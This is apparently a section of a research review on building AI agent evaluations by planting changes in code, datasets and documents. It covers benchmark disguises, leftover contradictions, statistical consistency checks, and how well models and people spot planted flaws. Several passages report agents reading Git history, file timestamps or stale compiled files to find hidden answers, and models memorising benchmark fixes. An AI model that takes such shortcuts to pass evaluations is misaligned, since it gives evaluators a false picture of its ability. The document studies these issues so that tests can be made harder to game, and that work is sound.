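In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make relevant information harder to find. They route imports through four extra files, rename the file that needs fixing and put similar decoys beside it, and move constants into separate data files. In the timeout example, the 30 would move to a settings file and the program would load it from there. Validation scripts confirm that each project still behaves as before. Across eight models, the average share of bugs fixed fell from 66.80% to 49.78%, and the average number of files opened rose from 4.77 to 13.24. The extra searching could explain the drop even if the models had memorised nothing. In a real project, the decoys and import chains would also be obvious signs of editing.

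*Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (2025) uses a smaller disguise, replacing whole numbers with equivalent sums, so 30 might become 15 + 15. A search for "30" would miss the sum, and a programmer could have written something similar for good reasons (60 * 60 is a common way to write the number of seconds in an hour).

These three projects keep the program's behaviour the same, so a test suite is a natural check. A planted change alters behaviour on purpose, so some tests should fail. Each failure points to a dependent, but the passing tests give little information about the other dependents.

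*From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (Li, Su and Lyu, 2026) comes closer to a planted change. Its benchmark hides a value in a test, and an agent has to work it out from the project's code. The researchers have a language model change the constants and inputs in the test so that remembered answers are useless. They run the changed test, record the values it produces and have the model write new checks in the project's style. They discard any version that doesn't run, fails its new checks or calls the project's functions in a different order. The project's code doesn't change, so few other files can contradict the new values.

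DeepSeek-v3.1-Terminus scored 73.15% on the original tests and 60.96% on the changed ones. The paper also reports a memorisation rate of 10.71%, the share of tasks that the agent solved in the original form but not in the changed form. These figures can't all describe the same tasks, because the score fell by 12.19 points and the fall can't exceed the share of tasks that went from right to wrong. The memorisation rate also includes tasks that the agent failed for reasons other than memorisation, such as harder arithmetic.

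Hsu and colleagues instead use one specification to generate a reference program in Python, its translation into TypeScript, and 576 checks of the translation. This is the code equivalent of generating two versions of a document from one list of facts. They confirm that the translation passes all 576 checks before the update and fails some afterwards, so any lost point comes from the update.

### Finding stale comments and documentation

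Compilers don't check a README against the code, so a person or a language model has to. Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025) found in *DocPrism* that a model with ordinary instructions flagged 98% of functions as inconsistent with their documentation. A major reason was that the model treated normal omissions of detail as errors. Their method, which focuses on incorrect statements, cut the share of flagged functions to 14% and raised F1 from 0.22 to 0.77.

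An evaluator can use the same distinction by looking for sentences in the documentation that the code makes false and ignoring what the documentation leaves out. As with documents, checking the code and documentation before and after the change separates new contradictions from old ones. There may be many old ones, since Xu and colleagues estimate that at least 11% of the code and documentation pairs they studied, across four programming languages, contain an error. A README that still gives 30 seconds would therefore not look very strange, but it could spoil the test if the agent took its answer from there.

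Running a large language model on every function in a large project can be expensive. *CCISolver* (2025) uses a small model to look for mismatches between functions and their comments, and calls a large language model only to repair the ones it finds. But tools that compare a function with its own comment won't check a README or an error message in another file, so for the timeout, the evaluator would still have to search for "30", "90", "half a minute" and "a minute and a half".

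### Version history

Most projects use Git, a program that records each saved set of changes as a commit. The old value stays in that record even after the evaluator has updated every file. If the evaluator doesn't commit the change, one Git command will show that 45 replaced 30.

Agents do use this record. In an early round of Hsu and colleagues' experiment, 19 of 24 sessions compared the files with the previous commit to see which values had changed. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that found the original repair for a security bug by searching the history once for the issue number. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that some of its test environments still contained later commits with the fixes. Removing them lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 percentage points and Kimi 2.6's by 5.0, and none of the eight models scored higher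 afterwards. Disconnecting the online copy had not been enough, because the history was also stored locally.

There are several ways to close this route, each with a drawback. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* replaces the Git history with a single commit. This is simple, but a mature project with one commit looks odd, and a changelog may mention commits that no longer exist. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bars two Git commands for viewing history and fails any run that used them. Other commands can show the same values, and an unexplained ban could make an agent suspicious.

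*SWE-Time* (2026) cuts the history off at a date and keeps the original identifier of every earlier commit. That works for hiding a later fix, but not for a planted change, because the earlier commits contain the old value and the evaluator would have to rewrite them. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents and the previous commit's identifier, so changing one old commit changes its identifier and those of all the commits that follow. Links, release labels and digital signatures that refer to the old identifiers would no longer match.

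Adding the planted change as an ordinary commit with a plausible author, date and reason is often easier. This keeps the history consistent, because programmers change defaults all the time. The disadvantage, as with a new changelog entry, is that the agent can learn the new value from the commit. The evaluator could accept this if the test only measures whether the agent's answer reflects the current project, not which file the agent read.

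Other traces lie outside Git. One of Hsu and colleagues' sessions used the files' modification times to see which ones an update had replaced. When the team gave every file the same recent time, another session concluded that everything had been rewritten, so the team used the project's oldest time instead. They also found compiled files, which Python saves to start programs faster, that still contained values from an older version. Two sessions relied on these and scored lower as a result. An evaluator should delete such files and rebuild the project from the altered code.

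### Public copies

If the project is public, the original timeout may also appear in other people's copies, on the site that distributes the software, in online documentation and in answers on programming forums, none of which the evaluator can edit. Blocking internet access keeps the agent from looking these up during the test, but an installed copy of the software on the test machine might still contain the old value.

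*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) acknowledges that its protections prevent an agent from retrieving a public fix but not from remembering one it learned in training. Before their main experiment, Chen and colleagues gave models part of each SWE-bench Verified bug report and no access to the code. For every model, human experts found signs that it had memorized material from more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18%, the model recalled specific lines of the fix or details of its tests.

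*SWE Atlas* (2026) checked for memorisation by comparing successful solutions with the published ones. The overlap in added lines averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4, on a scale where 1 means identical. The paper treats this as evidence, though not proof, that the models mostly wrote their own solutions. This kind of comparison would not help detect memorisation of the timeout, because the agent only has to remember one number.

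An agent that reports 30 after the change may therefore have remembered the public version. As with documents, using a private fact mostly avoids this problem. If the test requires a public project, the evaluator can first ask the model for the default without giving it any files, and choose a different fact if the model answers 30.

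## Carrying a change through a dataset

Many dependencies in a dataset follow exact rules, and a program can check those rules on every record after a change. This makes leftover contradictions easier to find than in prose, as long as the evaluator knows all the rules. Deciding which values to change when a record breaks a rule is often harder.

### The rules in a dataset

Statistical offices write such rules to catch mistakes in survey answers. The first three examples in the table come from the United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994), a handbook for national statistical offices. The last two are standard in databases.

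| Rule | Example | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed range | Age is above 0 and below 120 | Age 34 becomes 134 |
| Valid combination | Anyone married is over 14 | A married person's age becomes 12 |
| Total | A farm's fields add up to its total acreage | One field grows by 10 acres |
| Unique key | No two customers have the same number | Customer 17 becomes 18, which is already taken |
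| Reference between tables | Every order contains the number of a real customer | Customer 17 becomes 99, but the orders still contain 17 |

A broken reference can cause errors far from the planted change. A database can be set up to reject the new customer number, but a folder of spreadsheets can't. With spreadsheets, a program that matches orders to customers may drop customer 17's orders without an error message. The agent's totals would then be too low, and the evaluator might blame the agent for an error that the planted change caused.

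Changing one answer can also require another to be blank. Massoli (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing*, gives the example of a questionnaire that asks whether a household received a housing allowance and, if so, how much. If an evaluator changes the first answer from yes to no, the amount has to become blank. A zero would still break the rules, because the household should have skipped that question.

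### The Fellegi and Holt method

In 1976, the statisticians Fellegi and Holt published a method for repairing survey records, which the United Nations handbook reprints in full. The method finds the fewest fields that must change for a record to pass every rule, which keeps as much of the original data as possible. If errors are rare, the smallest set of fields is also the most likely to contain the real mistakes.

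One of their examples applies two rules to a record with three fields: age (0–14 or 15+), marital status, and relationship to the household head (head, spouse or other).

1. Nobody aged 0–14 has ever been married.
2. Only someone who is currently married can be the head's spouse.

The record describes a married person aged 0–14 who is the head's spouse. It breaks rule 1 and passes rule 2, and changing the marital status alone can't repair it. "Single" would satisfy rule 1 but break rule 2, because a single person can't be the head's spouse. "Divorced", "widowed" and "separated" would break both rules.

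Anyone aged 0–14 must be single, and a single person can't be the head's spouse. Together, these two rules imply a third, that no one aged 0–14 can be the head's spouse.

3. Nobody aged 0–14 is the head's spouse.

The record breaks rules 1 and 3, and age is the only field that appears in both. Changing the age to 15+ repairs the record.

Fellegi and Holt also give a mechanical way to derive implied rules. It treats each rule as a forbidden combination of values.

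| | Age | Marital status | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 forbids | 0–14 | Ever married | Any |
| Rule 2 forbids | Any | Not currently married | Spouse |
| Rule 3 forbids | 0–14 | Any | Spouse |

The first step is to choose a field to eliminate, here marital status, and combine the values that the rules forbid for it. "Ever married" and "not currently married" together include every status. For each of the other fields, the new rule keeps only the values that appear in both old rules, which are ages 0–14 and "spouse". Anyone aged 0–14 who is recorded as a spouse therefore breaks rule 1 or rule 2, whatever their marital status.

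Fellegi and Holt proved that this approach works in general. If the list includes all the implied rules and every broken rule contains at least one of the chosen fields, some combination of new values for those fields will pass every rule. Without the implied rules, this is not guaranteed, as the failed attempt to change the marital status shows.

### Keeping the planted value fixed

Statisticians use this method to repair errors, so it may change any field. An evaluator needs it to keep the planted value and make the other fields fit.

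Suppose the original record describes a married woman of 34 who is the head's spouse, and the evaluator changes her age to 12. The altered record is the same as the one in the example. The usual repair would raise her age to 15 or more, which would undo the planted change. The evaluator must instead find the smallest set of *other* fields that covers the broken rules. With her age held at 12, both marital status and relationship must change, because only a new marital status can satisfy rule 1 and only a new relationship can satisfy rule 3.

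Her marital status becomes "single", but her relationship could be either "head" or "other". Both pass the rules, although a 12-year-old head of household would be strange. Fellegi and Holt suggest borrowing the value from a record that already passes the rules, which helps preserve the normal pattern of the data. If the evaluator borrows from other 12-year-olds, the value will almost always be "other".

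The household may still contain a contradiction, because the head's record presumably still lists him as married, but nobody in the household is now his spouse. The three rules each apply to one person at a time, so they can't detect this. The evaluator would need another rule that compares people in the same household.

The method becomes difficult with many fields and rules. Massoli notes that finding the smallest set of fields is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. The implied rules can also be too numerous to list. Winkler and Chen (2001) mention situations with more than 10³⁰ distinct patterns of rules.

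Massoli's framework avoids listing them. It checks each proposed correction against the original rules and adds up the violations, with a weight for each type. The sum is zero only if the corrected record satisfies every rule. A sum of zero shows that the correction is consistent, but not that it is the smallest.

When an evaluator alters a single short record, a simpler method is to try changing each other field alone, then every pair, and so on, checking the whole record each time. The first set that works is the smallest, and this search doesn't require any implied rules.

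### Totals and other linear rules

After an edit, one matrix equation can check whether a table's totals still add up. Let *x* be the list of all the numbers in the table, including the totals. Each rule for a total is a sum that must equal zero, such as 30 + 20 − 50 = 0. If each row of the matrix *A* contains the coefficients of one rule, the table is consistent when *Ax* = 0.

Let *d* be the list of amounts that an edit adds to each number, with zeros for the numbers it leaves alone. The altered table is *x* + *d*, and

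*A*(*x* + *d*) = *Ax* + *Ad* = *Ad*,

because *Ax* is already zero. The edit therefore passes the rules exactly when *Ad* = 0. The smallest consistent edit is the *d* with the fewest non-zero entries that satisfies this condition and makes the intended change to the chosen cell.

The following table gives the sales of two shops.

| | Tea | Coffee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shop | 30 | 20 | 50 |
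| Second shop | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Suppose the evaluator raises the first shop's tea sales from 30 to 35. Another number in the same row and another in the same column must then change. The change in the row also affects a second column, where another number must change too. So at least four numbers must change, and there are four ways to do it with exactly four.

| What happens | Numbers that change |
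|---|---|
| The first shop sells five more teas | Tea 30 → 35, first shop's total 50 → 55, tea total 40 → 45, grand total 100 → 105 |
| Every total stays fixed | First shop's tea 30 → 35 and coffee 20 → 15, second shop's tea 10 → 5 and coffee 40 → 45 |
| Five tea sales move between shops | First shop's tea 30 → 35, second shop's tea 10 → 5, shop totals 50 → 55 and 50 → 45 |
| Five of the first shop's coffees become teas | First shop's tea 30 → 35 and coffee 20 → 15, tea total 40 → 45, coffee total 60 → 55 |

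All four edits change the same number of values, but they differ in how many facts the evaluator chooses to alter. The first alters one sales figure and updates three totals that depend on it, while the second alters all four sales figures. The first is usually better because the evaluator chooses to alter only one fact.

Keeping the totals fixed makes sense if they also appear somewhere the evaluator can't edit, such as a published filing. But the agent's task must then involve the individual sales figures.

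*A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* counts operations instead of fields, and one operation can change several values. Moving five tea sales from one shop to the other could then count as one operation.

Inequalities need a different check, because whether an edit passes depends on the original values as well as on the amounts added. Suppose a customer places an order on 3 March, the company dispatches it on 5 March and it arrives on 9 March. Dispatch can't come before the order, and arrival can't come before dispatch. If the evaluator moves the arrival to 4 March, only the dispatch date has to change. If the arrival moves to 1 March, the order date must change too, because the two rules together imply that arrival can't come before the order.

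*Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes a method that derives such hidden rules and then adjusts the values in a chosen order. Each value changes as little as possible, and the values before it stay fixed. An evaluator could put the planted value first, so that the others adjust to it.

The smallest adjustment isn't always the most natural one, though. If the arrival date is 1 March, this method would also move the order and dispatch dates to 1 March, the nearest date the rules allow. The record would be consistent, but same-day delivery might be unusual for that company.

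### Averages and rounding

A dataset often comes with summary figures, such as averages in a results table or an accompanying report. These depend on every record, so the evaluator should recalculate them after a change. If a tool like CrossData links the report's text to the table, it can do some of this automatically.

Rounding sometimes makes a repair unnecessary. In the sales report from earlier, North's share rounds to 48% for any whole sales figure from 118 to 122. Changing one of *n* answers by *c* moves their average by *c*/*n*. With 1,000 answers, a change of 1 moves the average by 0.001, so an average printed to two decimal places stays the same about nine times out of ten. With 28 answers, the same change moves the average by about 0.036, so the printed figure has to change. A planted change small enough to disappear in rounding may also leave the agent's correct output unchanged.

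If the evaluator plants the change in an average itself, the new average may be impossible. Brown and Heathers (2016) introduced the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) to check for this in whole-number data, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The sum of the answers must be a whole number, so the average must be a whole number divided by the number of answers.

Suppose a table gives an average of 5.19 for 28 whole-number answers. The sum would have to be about 28 × 5.19 = 145.32. The nearest whole numbers, 145 and 146, give averages of 5.18 and 5.21, so no set of 28 whole-number answers has an average that rounds to 5.19.

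An average of 28 answers can end in only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimal digits, so an evaluator who invents an average without checking has about a 72% chance of choosing an impossible one. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the sum first and dividing it by 28. With 100 answers or more, every pair of digits is possible, so the test can't detect anything at two decimal places.

Impossible averages are common in published work. Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent psychology articles and could test 71. They found at least one apparently impossible average in 36 of those, and several in 16. A failed test doesn't prove anyone invented the data. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) stresses that the test requires whole-number data and a known sample size. For example, if each of the 28 people answered three questions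 and the table gives the average of all 84 answers, 5.19 is possible, because 436/84 is 5.190.

Standard deviations, which measure how spread out the data are, have similar limits. *GRIMMER basics*, a guide to the scrutiny software package for statisticians, describes a test of whether whole-number answers could produce both the average and the standard deviation. Suppose two people's answers average 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 6. The answers must be 3 and 4, 2 and 5, or 1 and 6, so the standard deviation can only be 0.71, 2.12 or 3.54. An evaluator who changes the average but keeps the old standard deviation could easily create an impossible pair.

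### Unusual values

A record can pass every exact rule and still contain an unusual value. The United Nations handbook describes checks that use current or past data to calculate a normal range for each value and flag anything outside it. An evaluator can run the same kind of check on a planted value before using it.

A value can also be normal on its own but strange beside another value in the same record. Suppose maths and physics scores at a school have a correlation of 0.9, and a student has average scores in both. The evaluator raises the maths score by two standard deviations, which is high but not extraordinary. If the relationship is linear, the expected physics score is now 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 standard deviations above average, and physics scores vary around that expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. The student's unchanged physics score is about four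 of these smaller standard deviations below the expected value.

Raising the physics score as well would hide the problem, but this would be an associational edit, because a maths score doesn't cause a physics score. A smaller increase in the maths score, of one standard deviation, would halve the gap. The evaluator could also choose a field that is only weakly correlated with the others.

Statisticians also look for values that are too stable, which the handbook calls inliers. The US Department of Agriculture checks reports from slaughterhouses this way. The number of hogs may be similar from week to week, but their total weight should vary at least a little. If it doesn't, someone may have copied last week's figure. The check also matters when an evaluator alters one week in a series and fills in the rest with values copied from the week before.

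### How often generated tables break the rules

Research on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) suggests that it is risky to have a model generate the altered records instead of editing them by hand. Stoian and Giunchiglia tested five generators on five datasets. In 13 of the 25 combinations, more than half the rows broke at least one rule, and in five combinations every row did. In *Evaluating Inter-Column Logical Relationships in Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, Long, Xu and Brintrup (2025) also found that existing methods often broke time sequences and geographical hierarchies in industrial data.

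The type of rule makes a large difference. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports violations in seven public datasets, averaged over four generators. Not every dataset had every type of rule.

| Type of rule | Example | Rows that broke at least one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | Subtotal = unit price × quantity | 98.2% to 100% |
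| Valid categories | Each postcode belongs to one state | 2.2% to 65.9% |
| Inequality | Delivery can't come before the order | 0% to 77.8% |

Equations did worst, probably because a generator that produces three plausible numbers will rarely make them fit exactly.

The usual quality scores for synthetic data can miss these violations. In *Synthesis Without Training*, Zhao, Raheem and colleagues (2026) tested generators on a census dataset that records education twice, as a qualification and as a number. Each of the 16 qualifications is always paired with one particular number. The table compares violations of this rule with the "trend" score, which measures how well a generator reproduces the correlations between columns (1 is best).

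| Generator | Rows that broke the rule | Trend score |
|---|---|---|
| TabTreeFormer | 61.1% | 0.972 |
| TabDiff | 0.190% | 0.973 |
| REaLTabFormer | 0.009% | 0.930 |
| GenScript | 0% | 0.858 |

TabTreeFormer broke the rule in most rows but had almost the best trend score. REaLTabFormer broke it in 0.009% of rows, or about three out of 32,561. The paper argues that rare violations can be worse than common ones because spot checks miss them and they cause problems later. GenScript is the team's own method, and some of the team work for the company Betterdata AI. GenScript's perfect result is unsurprising because a language model identified the rule and the generating program enforced it.

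Calculating dependent values works better than generating them. In *Dependency-aware synthetic tabular data generation*, Umesh, Schultz and colleagues (2025) tested six generators on an artificial table with 40 functional dependencies, where the value in one column determines the value in another. Four of the generators preserved none of the 40, though the measure is strict, since a single contradictory row counts as failure for that dependency. When the team generated only the independent columns and filled in the others by rule, three of those four preserved 70% of the dependencies and the fourth preserved 15%.

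These generators write entire tables, so their violation rates don't predict how often an evaluator would make a mistake when changing one record. The repair methods are more relevant. Zhao, Guan and Liu removed every violation of the rules they had found by correcting the categories first, then the equations, then the inequalities. In the last step, they held fixed every column that appeared in an equation, much as an evaluator holds a planted value fixed. On a basketball dataset, correcting the equations before the inequalities left no broken inequalities, while reversing those two steps left some in 24 of 36 runs.

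They also used language models to find the rules. For rules about categories, GPT-5.6 Luna had a precision and recall of 0.442 at detecting violations after a single request. Both rose to 0.974 when the model could test each proposed rule on all the available data, see the rows that broke it and try again. An evaluator could run the same process on the original dataset and then check the altered record against the rules it finds. A rule that holds in every original record may be a coincidence, but if the altered record is the only exception, the record is worth rechecking. This process covers only rules within a single row, so the evaluator has to check unique keys, references between tables and totals across rows separately.

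## Whether readers notice a leftover contradiction

Even with good tools, an evaluator will sometimes miss something that depends on the changed input. The best evidence on whether anyone notices comes from studies that plant contradictions in stories and research papers, then ask people or models to find them. An agent writing a monthly summary hasn't been asked to look for contradictions, so it would probably notice fewer than the same model does in these tests.

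### Continuity errors

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, study a kind of plot hole called a continuity error. Let F be the set of all the statements that are true in a story, and let φ be one of them. Then φ is a continuity error if

F without φ ⟹ not φ,

which means that the rest of the story implies that φ is false. A fuller version of the definition lets the reader add ordinary background knowledge. In the film *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, yet reporters spend the film trying to find out what his last word meant. The film never states that nobody hears the last word of a man who dies alone, but every viewer knows it.

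A leftover contradiction fits this definition. Suppose an evaluator lowers North's sales from 120 to 90 but leaves the total at 250. The three regional figures now add up to 220, which implies that the total is wrong. But the total and the other two regional figures imply that North sold 250 − 80 − 50 = 120, so the planted figure is a continuity error too. A reader can't tell from logic alone which of the two numbers to distrust.

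### How FlawedFictions makes a continuity error

Sclar and colleagues built a benchmark called FlawedFictions from old short stories, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends. They used language models to create each error in five steps.

1. Divide the story into three acts.
2. List the facts that the first act establishes, and pick one that matters moderately to the plot. Negating a trivial fact would change nothing later, and negating a central one would make the story nonsensical.
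3. Rewrite the whole story as if that fact were false, including whatever else has to change. A character with a new nationality may need a new name, for example.
4. Join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. Discard the unsuitable results.

The finished story resembles an input in which someone planted a change without updating the parts that depend on it. A fact stated in the first act is false in the later acts.

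The fifth step removes stories whose later acts didn't change and stories with more than five changes. Each additional edit gives the model another chance to reason wrongly about what follows from the negated fact, and a wrongly rewritten line may be compatible with the original fact. The limit also restricts the benchmark to contradictions with only a few conflicting lines. A contradiction might be easier to notice in a file where an evaluator forgot to update a dozen dependent details.

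A model then judged whether the changed lines created an error, and the team kept a story only if at least four of five attempts agreed. At least three people then rated each remaining story. They accepted 207 of about 300, so nearly a third of these deliberate contradictions did not convince a majority of readers, even with the suspect lines pointed out.

### How many readers found the errors

The benchmark has 414 stories, averaging about 730 words. Half have a planted error and half are unedited. Nine undergraduates studying English read 50 of the stories, with three readers per story. The table gives the share of stories that each reader classified correctly, along with a stricter score that requires a reader who reports an error to point to the right sentences.

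| Reader | Accuracy | Stricter score | Accuracy on longer stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 0.68 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 0.67 | 56% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 0.65 | 61% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 0.58 | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 0.38 | 53% |
| Always answering "no error" | 50% | 0.50 | 51% |

Most models did little better than chance on the longer stories, which had 1,200 to 4,000 words. Many of the files an agent works with are much longer.

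More reasoning gave little benefit. Raising o1's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its accuracy from 71% to 69%. For o3-mini, accuracy rose from 55% to 63%, but the stricter score fell from 0.52 to 0.47. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, improving from 66% to 73% with extended thinking. Sclar and colleagues often saw reasoning models keep pursuing a mistaken hypothesis.

People erred mostly by overlooking details, so they missed more errors than the best models but raised fewer false alarms. Models misread the plot. They treated a character's bluff as an inconsistency, lost count of who was still alive, or objected to magic in a fairy tale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a contradiction when a character who had said he wouldn't try any suit more than once tried several suits.

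These results are out of date, because newer models have replaced all of those in the table. They still show that careful human readers missed or misjudged about a quarter of the stories, even when they were looking for an error and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

### What the detector found in unedited stories

The team also ran its best detector on unedited stories. The detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second model call to check each reported error, flagged errors in 14% of the benchmark's 207 original stories and 31% of 200 fairy tales from another collection.

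Those percentages mix real errors with false alarms. Old stories do contain mistakes. Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, put Dr Watson's war wound in his arm in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in the next. But the detector was also unreliable, and was right only 60% of the time on the longer stories in the main test. A flag on an altered file is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator missed something, unless the same check finds nothing in the original version.

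The detector flagged 31% of the original stories and at least 45% of each model's summaries of them. In one tale, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. A summary left out the waking, so the dragon chased the prince while still asleep. Deleting a sentence from a report can leave the same kind of gap.

### Flaws planted in research papers

Business reports are more like research papers than fairy tales, because they draw conclusions from figures. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) tested whether programs that write peer reviews react when a paper's conclusions no longer follow from its results.

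They represent each paper as a graph with three levels. Results support conclusions, and conclusions support findings, which are the paper's main claims. A finding is sound only if its conclusions are sound and together support it, and the same rule applies to conclusions and their results. The language model GPT-4o-mini extracts this graph from the paper and records which passages express each item. It then breaks one link in one of three ways.

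- **Finding:** The model overstates a main claim. It can turn a correlation into a cause, reverse cause and effect, or remove a condition. In one paper, "outperforms text-only baselines" became "outperforms all existing models".
- **Conclusion:** The model adds something that the experiments never showed. A 5% improvement in accuracy gained a further claim of "an even greater improvement of 7%".
- **Result:** The model weakens or negates a result but keeps the conclusion. In one table, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

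The model next uses the recorded passages to find and edit the text, tables and captions affected by the change. It doesn't alter the figures themselves. Each flawed paper has 2.6 edits on average, and a second check rejects versions that are implausible or that change too much. The edits revise the places that state the altered item but, by design, leave its link to the rest of the argument broken.

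Three researchers in language processing examined 92 of the flawed papers. They judged that 90.2% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% were minimal. However, they agreed only weakly on which edits did harm (0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some edits, such as inserting the word "significant", were ambiguous. Of the items in the graph the model extracted, 77% were factually accurate.

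The main test compared reviews of 133 original papers with reviews of 391 flawed versions and 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling, passive sentences or a different layout. For each review, Dycke and Gurevych recorded the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. A useful reviewer should become more critical after a real flaw than after a harmless change.

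None of the 12 reviewing systems showed a statistically significant reaction to the planted flaws on any of the three measures. To check that the method could detect a reaction, the researchers also simulated a reviewer that mentions every planted flaw and lowers its score. This simulated reviewer differed significantly on all three measures.

The harmless edits alone changed the reviews a lot. Depending on the system, the reviews of an original paper and its harmless version shared only 27% to 57% of their combined statements. That much variation could hide a modest reaction to a flaw. Suppose a reviewer notices one flaw in five and lowers its score by a point each time. Its average score falls by only 0.2 points, which is hard to detect if changing the spelling can move individual scores by more. The lack of a detectable change in average reviews therefore leaves open whether some reviews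 mentioned the flaw.

### How often reviews mention the flaw

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) counted those mentions in reviews of 115 of the same papers, each in three flawed versions. They used a language model to check whether any weakness listed in a review identified the planted flaw. The table gives the percentage of flaws that each of several systems identified.

| System | Underlying model | Finding | Result | Conclusion | All |
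|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | Qwen3-8B | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| ReviewRL | Qwen3-8B | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| CycleReviewer | Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

ProReviewer, the team's own system, reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, open questions and notes. It can change a claim's status when later evidence contradicts it, but it still missed nearly three-quarters of the flaws. The true detection rates may be slightly lower than the table shows, because when people checked a sample of the judge's decisions, about 12% of the credited detections were wrong.

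Fang and colleagues examined 50 undetected flaws of each type, and the log helps explain why the system missed them. In about half the cases involving altered results, the system had not compared the changed value with the corresponding table or figure. In one case, the altered table no longer showed an improvement, but the system accepted the text's claim of one. Among the missed findings, reversals of cause and effect were the hardest to detect, because "A causes B" and "B causes A" can both sound reasonable.

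In 44% of the cases where the final review missed an altered conclusion, the system had recorded the inconsistency in its log but filled the review with other complaints, such as missing comparisons. So an evaluator can't infer that an agent noticed nothing because it didn't mention an inconsistency. A summary has even less room than a review for remarks about odd figures.

### An audit with newer models

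Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, report much higher detection rates. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. All the papers appeared after the tested models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have been trained on the correct versions. Each altered copy contained four errors: one in the numbers, one in the mathematics, one in the citations and one from a general category that ranges from typos to contradictions between sections.

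Many of the numerical errors are leftover contradictions, because the team changed a value in one place but not elsewhere. One abstract described 140 dwarf galaxies while the table listed 14. Another paper claimed a 200-fold speedup from 13 hours, but the altered text gave the new time as 6 minutes instead of 4.

The table shows the percentage of errors detected by some of the 12 systems. The first figure in each cell is for astrophysics and the second for machine learning.

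| System | Numbers | General | Mathematics | Citations | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 80.0 / 80.0 | 66.7 / 68.9 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 22.2 / 28.9 | 60.5 / 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence request | 55.8 / 55.6 | 48.8 / 66.7 | 32.5 / 40.0 | 9.3 / 13.3 | 36.7 / 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 13.3 / 4.4 | 26.7 / 28.9 | 2.4 / 11.1 | 4.4 / 0.0 | 11.9 / 11.1 |
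| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 79.5 / 91.1 | 72.7 / 84.4 | 75.6 / 91.1 | 18.2 / 57.8 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 79.1 / 84.4 | 58.1 / 68.9 | 55.0 / 77.8 | 20.9 / 57.8 | 53.3 / 72.2 |
| Skepthical | 80.0 / 91.1 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 46.7 / 53.3 | 70.6 / 76.7 |

Skepthical, the team's own reviewer, combines models from three companies, runs code to check calculations and retrieves the cited papers. Retrieving them gave it a large lead on astrophysics citations, where the paper contradicts an outside source.

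The team also graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant. The next table averages the detection rates over the systems that found more than a few errors, again with astrophysics first.

| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 53.6 / 57.0 | 58.7 / 69.6 | 72.0 / 71.1 |
| General | 53.5 / 71.1 | 41.0 / 45.2 | 69.3 / 80.7 |
| Mathematics | 47.3 / 54.8 | 40.4 / 58.5 | 59.3 / 64.4 |
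| Citations | 8.7 / 21.5 | 13.1 / 31.1 | 24.3 / 51.9 |

The dip in the general category matters most for planted changes. The systems found subtle errors, such as typos, more often than clear errors, including conflicts between the methods and the results, although the clear errors do more damage. Blatant errors, such as an abstract that contradicts the body, were the easiest to find.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags raised on unaltered copies were judged clearly false. Language models also did most of this grading. One of the researchers checked 132 of the models' detection decisions on a single paper and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models had credited a detection that the researcher rejected.

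The instructions made a large difference. Claude Code, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 that can run programs, found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when asked in one sentence for a referee report, and 61.0% when given detailed instructions and the same tools. On the machine learning papers, the figures were 34.4% and 73.3%. In the astrophysics runs, the agent with the short request read each paper and replied without running any code, while the agent with detailed instructions wrote 21 scripts to check calculations. An agent that is able to find a contradiction may therefore miss it because it doesn't look.

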